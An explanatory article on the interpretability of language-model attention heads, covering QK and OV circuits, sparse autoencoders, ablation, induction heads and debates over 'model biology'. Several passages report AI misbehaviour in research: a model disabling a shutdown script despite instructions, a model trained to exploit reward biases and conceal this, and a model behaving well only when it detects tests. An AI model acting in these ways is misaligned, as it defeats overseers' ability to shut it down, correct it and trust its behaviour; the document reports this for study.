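# Model Biology and the Open Problems of Attention: Where the Heads of a Language Model Attend, and Why

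## How an attention head works

An attention head is a component of a language model that moves information from one place in a text to another. Heads are part of the transformer, the neural-network design behind most present-day language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Training adjusts the numbers inside all the heads until the model as a whole predicts text well. Engineers don't decide what each head will do, so researchers have to find out afterwards. Some of them study the trained network as biologists study an organism, by observing it, dissecting it and disturbing it. This work is called model biology.

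The main thing to find out about an attention head is where it attends and why. Understanding the mechanics takes only a little linear algebra. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out a notation for them that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still use.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. A short common word is usually one token, while a longer or rarer string takes several. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the year 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability" (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, *HeadVis*, 2026).

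The model converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added since. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into a number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers give the model's prediction of the next token.

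Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The MLP applies the same calculation to each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, passing the result through a simple non-linear function and multiplying by another matrix. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but only the heads can move information from one position to another. The stream at a position therefore begins as a description of one token and gathers, layer by layer, information that heads bring in from earlier tokens. As a result, a head in the middle of a model may attend to a word that means little by itself because an earlier head has stored information there.

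The heads of a layer work in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer's output as the joined results of all the heads multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to each head adding its own contribution to the residual stream, so researchers can study one head at a time.

### One head, step by step

Take two positions in a text: a query position q, which attends, and a key position k, which is a candidate for its attention. Write x_q and x_k for the residual stream vectors there. The head has a matrix W_Q that turns x_q into a short query vector, and a matrix W_K that turns x_k into an equally short key vector. "Short" often means 64 or 128 numbers, the head dimension. The dot product of the two vectors is the attention score. Since both steps are matrix multiplications, they collapse into one expression:

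score(q, k) = (W_Q x_q)ᵀ (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Working models also divide the score by the square root of the head dimension, which Vaswani and colleagues justify with a small calculation. If the entries of the query and key vectors vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two vectors of length 64 has a variance of 64, so scores would often differ by 8 or more. The next step would then put nearly all the weight on one position, and the head would learn very slowly. Dividing by 8 brings the variance back to 1. Models also normalise the stream before each read. Elhage and colleagues mostly fold this step into the neighbouring matrices, and the formulas here leave it out.

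A head in a language model of this kind computes scores only for the current position and those before it. A mask sets all later positions to minus infinity, because a model that could see the next token would have nothing to predict. Softmax then turns the remaining scores into weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

A(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) / Σ_j exp(score(q, j))

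The weights are positive and sum to one, and together they form the attention pattern. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the middle score rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first position loses almost a third of its weight although its own score has not changed. Explaining why a head attended to a position therefore requires explaining the other positions' scores as well as its own. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

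The head must still produce something to write. A third matrix, W_V, extracts a value vector from the stream at each attended position. The head averages these value vectors with the attention weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, converts the average into a vector of the stream's full size. Again the steps collapse:

output(q) = Σ_k A(q, k) W_OV x_k, where W_OV = W_O W_V

Suppose the first of the three positions would contribute 3 units along some direction and the others none. The head then writes 2.0 units with the original weights and 1.4 after the middle score changes.

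Elhage and colleagues divide the head into a QK circuit, which produces the attention pattern, and an OV circuit, which determines what the head copies and how it writes it. In very small models with a single attention layer, they found heads that raise the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". But the OV circuit has access only to the attended token, "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" whichever preposition came before. The same head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Because the two circuits are separate, experimenters can run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. Any effect that remains in the second run cannot have come from a change in where heads attend.

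A head must always attend to something, because its weights sum to one. When no token matches its query, a head usually puts its weight on an uninformative token, often the first in the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Elhage and colleagues describe this behaviour without using that name. In their two-layer models, certain heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. When there was no earlier occurrence, these heads attended to a special token at the start of the text. The value vectors at sinks are small, so the head copies very little from them. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.05 adds less to the head's output than a weight of 0.1 on one of length 2. Elhage and colleagues therefore often plot each weight multiplied by the length of its value vector, which hides most of the sinks.

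### Low rank, and a score that splits into pairs

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. In most of Elhage and colleagues' small models, the stream had 768 dimensions and each of the 12 heads had a head dimension of 64. W_QK is then a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank cannot exceed 64 because everything passing through it has to fit into 64 numbers. At least 704 of the 768 independent directions at the query position therefore make no difference to the score. The same holds on the key side, and for W_OV, which copies information through a value vector of 64 numbers. Each head therefore has access to only a small part of the stream, and two heads can easily use parts that do not overlap.

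The score is also bilinear, which means that it is linear in x_q when x_k stays fixed and linear in x_k when x_q stays fixed. The practical value of this is that sums multiply out. If the query-side vector is a sum of two parts, a + b, and the key-side vector is c + d, then

score = aᵀ W_QK c + aᵀ W_QK d + bᵀ W_QK c + bᵀ W_QK d

and one can see which pair of parts the score came from. With a sensible way of cutting the stream into parts, this expansion becomes an explanation of the score, and QK attribution is the name for it when the parts are recognisable properties of the text. It stops at softmax, which is not linear. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, list this among the limits of their method: they can decompose the score at every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the low or negative scores elsewhere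 that helped one position win.

### What rotary position encoding adds

Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula for the score depends on where the tokens stand. Vaswani and colleagues dealt with this by adding a position-dependent vector to each token at the start. The most common method now, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), is rotary position encoding. It treats the query and key vectors as a series of pairs of numbers, takes each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point around the origin by an angle that is, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) puts it, a multiple of the position. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends only on the difference between their angles. Position thus enters the score only as the distance between query and key, and the rotation leaves the lengths of the vectors unchanged, as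 *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes. The formula becomes

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ R(k − q) W_K x_k

where R(k − q) is the rotation for that distance. In effect the head has a slightly different W_QK for every distance, each still of rank 64 at most if the head dimension is 64.

The pairs turn at different speeds. Pair number ℓ, counting from zero, turns by b^(−2ℓ/d) radians per token, where d is the head dimension and b is a constant. With d = 64 and b = 10,000 (the constant that Vaswani and colleagues used in their own position vectors), the fastest pair completes a circle in a little over 6 tokens and the slowest in about 47,000. Some dimensions of a head therefore respond to whether a word is adjacent, while others barely respond to distance within a page. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026)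 shows this spread in a plot. Rotary encoding acts inside the head and puts no position information into the residual stream, so an explanation of attention based only on the stream's contents will miss the part of the score that comes from distance.

### Two senses of "attention direction"

People who write about attention use the word "direction" in two senses. One is the direction in the text from a token to the token it attends to, such as from "ability" back to "interpret" or from a pronoun back to a name. Because of the mask, a token can attend only to earlier tokens or to itself. A researcher can read this kind of direction off the attention pattern.

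The other concerns the vector space. A head reads certain directions in the residual stream, and the amount of such a direction at the query or key position raises or lowers the score. The simplest head has a W_QK of rank one, the product of a query-side direction u and a key-side direction v. Its score is (u · x_q)(v · x_k). If the query position has 2 units of u and the key position has 3 units of v, the score is 6. If the query position has no u, the score is zero whatever the key position contains. If it has a negative amount of u, the head attends less to the tokens it would otherwise favour. A real head's score is a sum of such products, up to 64 when the head dimension is 64.

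The attention pattern alone is not enough to identify the directions. A head that attends from a surname to a first name might be responding to names, to capital letters or to the previous token, and all three would produce similar patterns on ordinary prose.

### Features and the tools that find them

A feature is a direction in the stream that corresponds to one recognisable property of the text, such as "this token is a first name" or "the text is in French". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah uses features to describe heads. For a property X, there may be one feature for "X is here", another, prev(X), for "X was at the previous token", and a third, say(X), that pushes the model to produce X. The OV circuit of a copying head maps X to say(X), while the OV circuit of a head that attends to the previous token maps X to prev(X). Olah adds that he and his colleagues could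 not have written this in 2021 because they had no way to extract the features.

The obstacle was superposition, in which a network stores far more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active on any one token, the network can use these extra directions with only slight interference among features. The individual numbers in a vector then have no clear meaning, since each takes part in many features. Heads may have a similar problem. Researchers have found polysemantic heads, which carry out several unrelated behaviours, and some suspect attention superposition, in which single behaviours are spread across several heads.

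A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes a vector from the model and rebuilds it as a constant plus a weighted sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. Each direction's weight is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the use of many features at once. The average number of active features, known as L0, measures how simple the descriptions are. Luger and colleagues use a related network with ten million features. People or other models then name the features by inspecting the texts that activate them, so the labels are guesses of varying quality. The rebuilt vector is never exact, and Kamath and colleagues keep the leftover error as a separate term in their sums.

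Like an SAE, a transcoder has sparse features, but it has to produce a model layer's output from that layer's input rather than rebuild the vector it receives. The layer is usually an MLP, and the transcoder can stand in for it, so researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. Anthropic's researchers used transcoders to draw graphs of the steps by which a model reaches an answer. Such transcoders read and write at one position only, so every link between positions in these graphs ran through attention heads, and the graphs treated the attention patterns as given. They showed that information had moved from one word to another, but not why a head had attended there. To explain this, Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs, with one on the stream at every layer, because the alternatives they tried built up too much error from layer to layer. The drawback is that the steps through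 the MLPs in the new graphs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

### Ablation and steering

An attention pattern shows where a head's weight falls, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found attention weights that were very different from the original ones but gave the same predictions, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. To support a causal claim, an experimenter has to intervene in the model.

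Ablation means removing a component and measuring what changes. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a body of text. Mean ablation is usually safer because the later layers were never trained on a stream that lacked the head's usual contribution. If they fail after zero ablation, the failure may be due more to the unusual input than to the loss of the head's function. Even a clean result shows only that the model needs the head for a task. It doesn't show what the head does or whether it does the task alone.

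In steering, the experimenter raises or lowers a feature inside the running model, or rescales a head's output, instead of removing it, and checks whether behaviour shifts as the hypothesis predicts. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment in which Basile and colleagues rescaled the output of heads associated with colour in a model that handles both images and text. Multiplying it by −1 made the model leave colours out of its descriptions, and multiplying it by 5 made the model fill them with colour words. This tests what heads write. To test a claim about where heads attend, Kamath and colleagues scale a feature only where the QK circuits of chosen heads read it, and leave the rest of the stream unchanged. Any change in the answer must then come from those heads attending differently.

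Both methods are complicated by heads compensating for one another. When one head stops attending to a position, a head in a later layer sometimes starts to, which researchers call the hydra effect. Kamath and colleagues suspect that this is why they had to steer many heads at once to change an answer. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. A null result from ablating a single head is therefore weak evidence that the head doesn't matter, unless the experimenter also froze the other heads' patterns.

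## Studying a trained network as if it were an organism

A language model's heads and features develop during training, without an engineer designing them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training with evolution, which produces intricate organisms through simple principles. A biologist who understands natural selection still has to examine kidneys to learn how they work, and researchers in model biology study trained networks in the same way.

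Much of the comparison comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, says Olah was among the first to try to systematically study everything inside a network, when most people thought networks were impossible to understand.

### Olah's analogies

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah likens researchers who look inside networks to the first anatomists, who dissected bodies and described what they found before they had a theory to organise it. Some layers resemble tissues because their weights form distinctive patterns, and some components resemble brain regions because they specialise in one kind of task. Features, and the circuits of features that weights connect, are more like tiny veins, because there are a great many and researchers have to trace each one. Comparing several networks is a kind of comparative anatomy,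 and following a single network through training is a kind of developmental anatomy.

Olah takes a more technical analogy from genetics. Genes switch one another on and off, and biologists draw these influences as a graph called a transcription network. Certain small wiring patterns, called circuit motifs, recur throughout these graphs, and a biologist who knows what a motif does can skip much of the detail. Olah reports that one motif simplifies circuits in the early layers of vision networks by as much as 50 times. Lindsey and colleagues found another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote "Austin", but the Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. Biologists call this a coherent feedforward loop, because the direct and indirect routes push the same way.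 Biologists' methods for finding motifs are harder to borrow because, as Olah points out, they assume that most genes are not connected to one another, whereas the weights of a neural network usually connect almost everything in one layer to almost everything in the next.

Two of Olah's other comparisons bear on attention heads. In pleiotropy, one gene has several unrelated effects, much as a polysemantic head has several unrelated functions. In convergent evolution, separate lineages arrive at the same solution, as dolphins and bats did with echolocation. He compares this with universality, in which separately trained networks develop the same features and circuits. He notes that the comparison is loose, because echolocation is an ability, and it is hardly surprising that networks with similar training have similar abilities. Two networks that compute something with the same internal circuit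 are more like two animals in which the same mutation arose independently. If heads are universal in this sense, researchers can use a finding about one model to decide what to look for in the next.

Olah called the essay a rough, speculative note and said he might not stand by it after more thought. The analogies are useful for suggesting what to look for, but they are not evidence about any particular network.

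### What is easier than neuroscience, and what isn't

Earlier the same year, in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah listed the ways in which his work is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs, and the neurons stay the same from one day to the next, whereas a neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons in tissue that changes. Neuroscientists are also still trying to map the connectome, the graph of which neurons connect to which, and a finished map would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. For an artificial network, all of this is in the file of weights, so a researcher can calculate a head's W_QK by multiplying matrices from that file.

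Interventions are easy too. Neuroscientists can switch neurons on and off with light (optogenetics), while in an artificial network researchers can set any neuron to any value or rewrite a single connection. In image networks, they can also start from random noise and adjust it until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Features appear in the resulting picture because they made the neuron respond more, which helps distinguish a detector of dog heads from a detector of ears.

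A trained network also has fewer distinct parts to study than a brain. An image network typically applies the same detector at every place in the picture. By Olah's count, the early vision layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. Language models reuse weights in a similar way, running the same heads at every position in the text.

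The last advantage on Olah's list is that everyone can study the same specimen. Neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 is a car detector for every researcher who downloads the network, whereas each brain is different, and a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it. This advantage is weaker for commercial models. Luger and colleagues published views of all the heads in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, but only some of those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their public release leaves out the function for testing a head on new text.

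Even complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* recounts how Jonas and Kording applied a range of neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. Because people had designed the chip, they could compare the results with how it works. The methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not show how the chip processes information. A language model has no blueprint to compare against, so researchers have to test their explanations by intervening on the model.

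### What Anthropic's programme claims and admits

Lindsey and colleagues describe their tools as a microscope. They used a transcoder with 30 million features to draw graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time. Each graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so they treat it as a hypothesis and test it in the original model. For the Dallas prompt, they turned down the Texas features and turned up California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". We would not expect that from a model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, so the Texas step is probably real, although it works alongside the direct route.

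The researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. They call these cases "existence proofs" and say that each captures only a small fraction of what the model does. In about half of the rhyming couplets they studied, they found features for the planned rhyme word before the line began. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word. Some of their checks are partly circular because their interventions hold the earlier layers at fixed values, so certain effects there have to agree with the graph whether or not the graph is right. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They warn that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.

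One gap in the work of Lindsey and colleagues is that their graphs took attention patterns as given. In one of their cases, a user asks for a calculation in which the model has to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentions having got 4 by hand. The graph shows the model working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to give 0.8 as the cosine, but not why it attended to the user's 4 in the first place. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that features related to flattery or to the use of hints were responsible, and left the question to later work on attention.

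### Two uses of "model biology"

At Anthropic, model biology means the study of internal mechanisms, such as which features activate which and what a head reads. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind uses the same name for the study of what drives a model's behaviour, by whatever method works, including methods that don't involve looking inside the model.

The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, gives an example. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when it was notified that it would be shut down before it finished. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, and the model sometimes disabled it, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown, although its behaviour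 might have suggested a drive for self-preservation. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. This explains the behaviour well enough to correct it, but does not identify which heads or features were involved. A study of attention heads is model biology in Anthropic's sense, but in DeepMind's sense only if the heads help explain something the model did.

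Neither use refers to AI applied to biological data, such as networks that predict the shapes of proteins. Biologists use the term "model organism" for a species, such as the fruit fly, that they study in place of others. In AI safety, it means a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have some property, usually a bad one, so that they can test their methods against a known answer. For example, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Other researchers then tried to discover the hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues also examined this model and found a feature for the scoring biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the topic. Researchers in model biology can therefore study model organisms, but they mostly study ordinary models with no deliberately planted property.

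### General laws or single cases

Some researchers would rather look for general laws than dissect one circuit after another. *Interpretability through two lenses* makes their case by comparing biology with physics. On this view, the study of features and circuits adds to the complexity it is meant to reduce. Researchers attach extra networks to a model, and these produce millions of features that can combine in an astronomical number of ways. Physicists found that a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, were enough to describe a gas for many purposes, despite its countless molecules. The essay points to signs that something similar may hold for neural networks. For instance, many networks seem to follow similar paths through training, and a linear map can often align the internal representations of two networks.

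A reader objected in the comments that safety problems are often local. If a single rhyming sentence can bypass a model's safeguards, a quantity averaged over millions of parameters will not reveal the weakness. The reader also argued that a variable is only useful if it lets someone steer the model predictably and with little effort. The essay's author replied that the laws of thermodynamics were meant as an illustration, and that a principle can be useful without being precise, as the impossibility of perpetual motion is. The author agreed that the messy details were worth studying and asked only for more recognition of the other approach.

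The objection is strong for attention heads, because no average over the whole model can explain why a head attended from one word to another on a given page. But both sides rely on some of the same evidence. Physicists hope to turn the similarity between separately trained networks into a law. That similarity is close to what Olah calls universality, and without it each dissection would describe only one model.

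### How much understanding is enough

Olah has also compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the network's parameters are the program and its architecture is the machine that runs it. An engineer can hope to recover the whole program, but no biologist expects to describe a mouse completely. The DeepMind team had pursued something like the engineer's goal but gave it up.

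The team's reasons are mostly technical. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Superposition may extend across layers as well as within them. Models compensate for damage, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so producing one answer can take many steps, each of which depends on randomly sampled tokens. The team argues that partial understanding is often enough and that researchers should measure progress on concrete tasks, which it calls proxy tasks. It doesn't claim that complete understanding is impossible or that others should stop pursuing it.

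Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, in which the rate had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and it behaved well when it detected one. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda (2025) uses the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of course. The team had also expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but for the most part they did not. The team still rates sparse autoencoders highly for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, which is largely how researchers use them on attention heads.

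Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger often shows at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also argues that knowing why a safety method works gives people a better chance of predicting whether it will work on very different future models. As evidence of progress, he cites a 2022 circuit that explained a simple behaviour with more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. However, they trained these models from scratch to be easy to interpret, and he can only guess that the technique will extend to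 existing models. He also concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised.

One commenter replied to Gao that no one can fully understand a model because it absorbs more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty, they said, would mean ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the goal is only to have better arguments than before, they found it hard to see how it differs from the pragmatic one. DeepMind's position drew the opposite complaint in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reader doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and feared that demanding useful results within ten years would steer people away from such discoveries. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes in small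 steps.

The two camps disagree less about attention heads than about whole models. Fully explaining one head is a far smaller task than fully explaining a model. An account of a head can also meet DeepMind's standard, because the team accepts falsifiable predictions as a proxy task if the understanding they test serves a larger goal. Someone who claims to know what a head does can write new sentences, predict where the head will attend in them, and check the prediction.

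### Whether one specimen is enough

A finding about a head may not generalise from the prompts the researcher chose to other text, or from one model to others.

Luger and colleagues looked at attention heads across a broad range of text and concluded that a head's behaviour there rarely matches what one would infer from a narrow task. A researcher who studies a head only on multiple-choice questions will naturally describe it as a head for multiple-choice questions. Lindsey and colleagues face a similar problem because each of their graphs covers only one prompt. They look for the same features and connections in graphs of other prompts, and treat the overlap as a lower bound, since two features with different labels may serve the same function.

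Researchers disagree about which models are worth studying. DeepMind's team holds work on very small models such as GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because a finding there may be a quirk that large models don't share. Gao thinks small models are the right place to begin, because people who fully understood GPT-1 would learn a great deal about how to understand GPT-2, and might find motifs that recur in larger models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms they found operate beyond their examples, but say they can't guarantee it. Olah's evidence for universality comes largely from vision networks. The only way to find out whether a finding about an attention head generalizes is to look for the same head in other models and to test it on ordinary text as well as on chosen prompts.

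### Four obstacles

Nobody has an equivalent of the transcoder for an attention layer. Luger and colleagues named four obstacles when they released HeadVis, their viewer for attention heads, in May 2026. First, attention biology is largely unexplored. Researchers don't yet know what attentional features look like, so they study whole heads instead, and they have done little research on heads that work over long distances. Second, some heads are polysemantic, and a decomposition would have to separate their unrelated jobs into single-purpose units that together reproduce the original head. Third, superposition may spread one behaviour over several heads, none of which makes sense alone, although Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. Fourth, even a single-purpose unit may be high-rank, and researchers have little experience interpreting such objects.

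## How a head finds the word to repeat

Induction is the behaviour in which a model repeats a word because the text before it matches something earlier. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku receives this prompt:

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

The model continues with "Sally". This requires some head at the second "Aunt" to attend to "Sally". A head that simply attended to similar words would attend to the first "Aunt" instead, one position before the name.

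### Two heads in sequence

Elhage and colleagues worked out the classic explanation in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information from that token. At "Sally" it attends to "Aunt" and writes prev(Aunt), meaning "the previous token was Aunt", into the residual stream. At the second "Aunt", the query of an induction head in a later layer matches any key that contains prev(Aunt), so this head attends to "Sally". Its OV circuit then converts "Sally" into say(Sally), which leads the model to predict "Sally".

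An induction head can read only what earlier layers have written. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that a model with a single layer therefore has no induction heads.

In a small model, a researcher can check the match from the weights alone. The previous-token head writes W_OV(prev) x_A at "Sally", where x_A is the stream at the first "Aunt". When the induction head compares this with the stream at the second "Aunt", its score includes the term

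x_qᵀ W_QK(ind) W_OV(prev) x_A

The product of the two matrices in the middle should give a large value when the two tokens are the same and a small one otherwise. It should be roughly diagonal when written out feature by feature. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah adds that an induction head may also compare the token before the query with the token two places before the key. This comparison would contribute nothing here, because "visiting" comes before the first "Aunt" and a comma comes before the second. It would have strengthened the match if both phrases had been "my Aunt".

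Larger models are too complicated for this kind of check, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. They showed models a sequence of random tokens, repeated it, and looked for heads that attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and made the model more likely to predict it. The tokens had to be random because in ordinary prose a head could do well by attending to any word that might plausibly come next. A head that passes this test must be using the repetition rather than a memorised table of word pairs, since the rule works for any two tokens.

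Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models abruptly became better at using earlier context, which the researchers measured by comparing predictions of the 500th token in a text with predictions of the 50th. When they changed the architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads formed, the improvement shifted too. They proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. They rated the evidence for this as strong and causal in small models without MLPs, but medium and correlational in large ones.

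### What frozen attention patterns leave out

The two-head account predicts what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku but doesn't prove that it happens. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's first graphs of the model's computations and uses the Aunt Sally prompt to show where the method fails. The graph for this prompt has strong links from "Sally" features on the word "Sally" to say(Sally) features and to the final prediction, which means that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier.

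The graph treats each attention weight A(q, k) as a fixed number, so the calculation would look the same whether the head attended to "Sally" because it was a name, because it followed "Aunt" or because it was a certain distance away. Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could see this as a step backwards, since the older analysis of two-layer models did explain why a head attended to a particular position.

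### Multiplying out the score

QK attribution fills this gap by applying the bilinearity of the attention score to features. Kamath and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder for the layer in question, which rewrites the stream at both positions as a sum:

x_q = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + e_q

x_k = Σ_j c_j f_j + b + e_k

Here f_i and f_j are feature directions, a_i and c_j are the strengths at which those features are active, b is the autoencoder's constant term, and e_q and e_k are what it failed to reconstruct. Substituting both sums into x_qᵀ W_QK x_k gives

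score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms containing b or e

The quantity in brackets is the interaction strength of a pair of features. It depends only on the head's weights and the two directions, so it is the same for every text. The activations a_i and c_j change from one text to the next.

In an invented example, a query position has two active features with strengths 2 and 1, and a key position has two with strengths 3 and 1. The first query feature interacts with the first key feature at strength 1, and the second query feature with the second key feature at strength 2. The other two pairs do not interact.

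| | Key feature 1 (active at 3) | Key feature 2 (active at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Query feature 1 (active at 2)** | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 | 0 |
| **Query feature 2 (active at 1)** | 0 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 |

Leaving out the terms with b and e, the score is 6 + 2 = 8. The expansion predicts that removing key feature 1 would lower the score to 2, while removing key feature 2 instead would lower it to 6.

A variant of the Aunt Sally prompt has this structure. The relative is named Aunt Mary Sue, the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that a "Mary" feature on the query side interacted with a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side, as the two-head account predicts. Separately, a "name of aunt/uncle" feature on the query side interacted with the same kind of feature on the key side. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name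 of aunt/uncle", were small. A head that read only one direction on each side could not produce this pattern. In the invented example, the product of such a head's two cross strengths would have to equal the product of its two matching strengths, which is 2, so neither cross strength could be zero. The interactions for "Mary Sue" therefore need at least two independent pairs of directions.

Kamath and colleagues warn that even two pairs is a drastic simplification. They found other contributions, including one between the constant term on the query side and general name features on the key side. Because the constant is present at every position, this contribution draws the heads towards names regardless of the current word.

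The main practical difficulty is the number of terms. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token for their transcoders. With 100 features, a constant and an error on each side, one score has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms, and every head has a score for every pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and examine the largest first. This works when a few pairs make up most of the score. When a score comes from thousands of small contributions, the largest terms may explain little of it.

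The basic idea is older than Kamath and colleagues' paper. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used sparse features to analyse an induction circuit in GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, which presents work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, now shows lists of feature pairs for an open model, Qwen3-1.7B. These lists explain the attention of components that the team trained to replace the model's attention layers, so they explain the original heads only indirectly.

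### Finding the heads that mattered

A model has many heads, and most of them have nothing to do with a given answer. In the closest earlier work, on a different task, researchers had relied on a manual analysis to choose which heads to explain. Kamath and colleagues wanted to calculate, for each link in a graph, how much every head had contributed to it. They call this contribution the head loading. For a link from a source feature s at position p_s to a target feature t at position p_t in the next layer, the part that passes through attention is

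Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV(h) v_s) · A_h(p_t, p_s)

The source and target features have activations a_s and a_t and directions v_s and v_t. Each term in the sum belongs to one head h. The bracket measures how well the head's OV circuit converts the source feature into the target feature. The last factor is the head's attention weight from the target position to the source position.

Suppose a_s is 2 and a_t is 1. A head with an OV match of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 0.8. A head with an OV match of 2 and a weight of only 0.1 has a loading of 0.4. A third head might put a weight of 0.9 on the same word and have a loading of zero because it copies something else, yet someone who looked only at attention patterns would pick it first.

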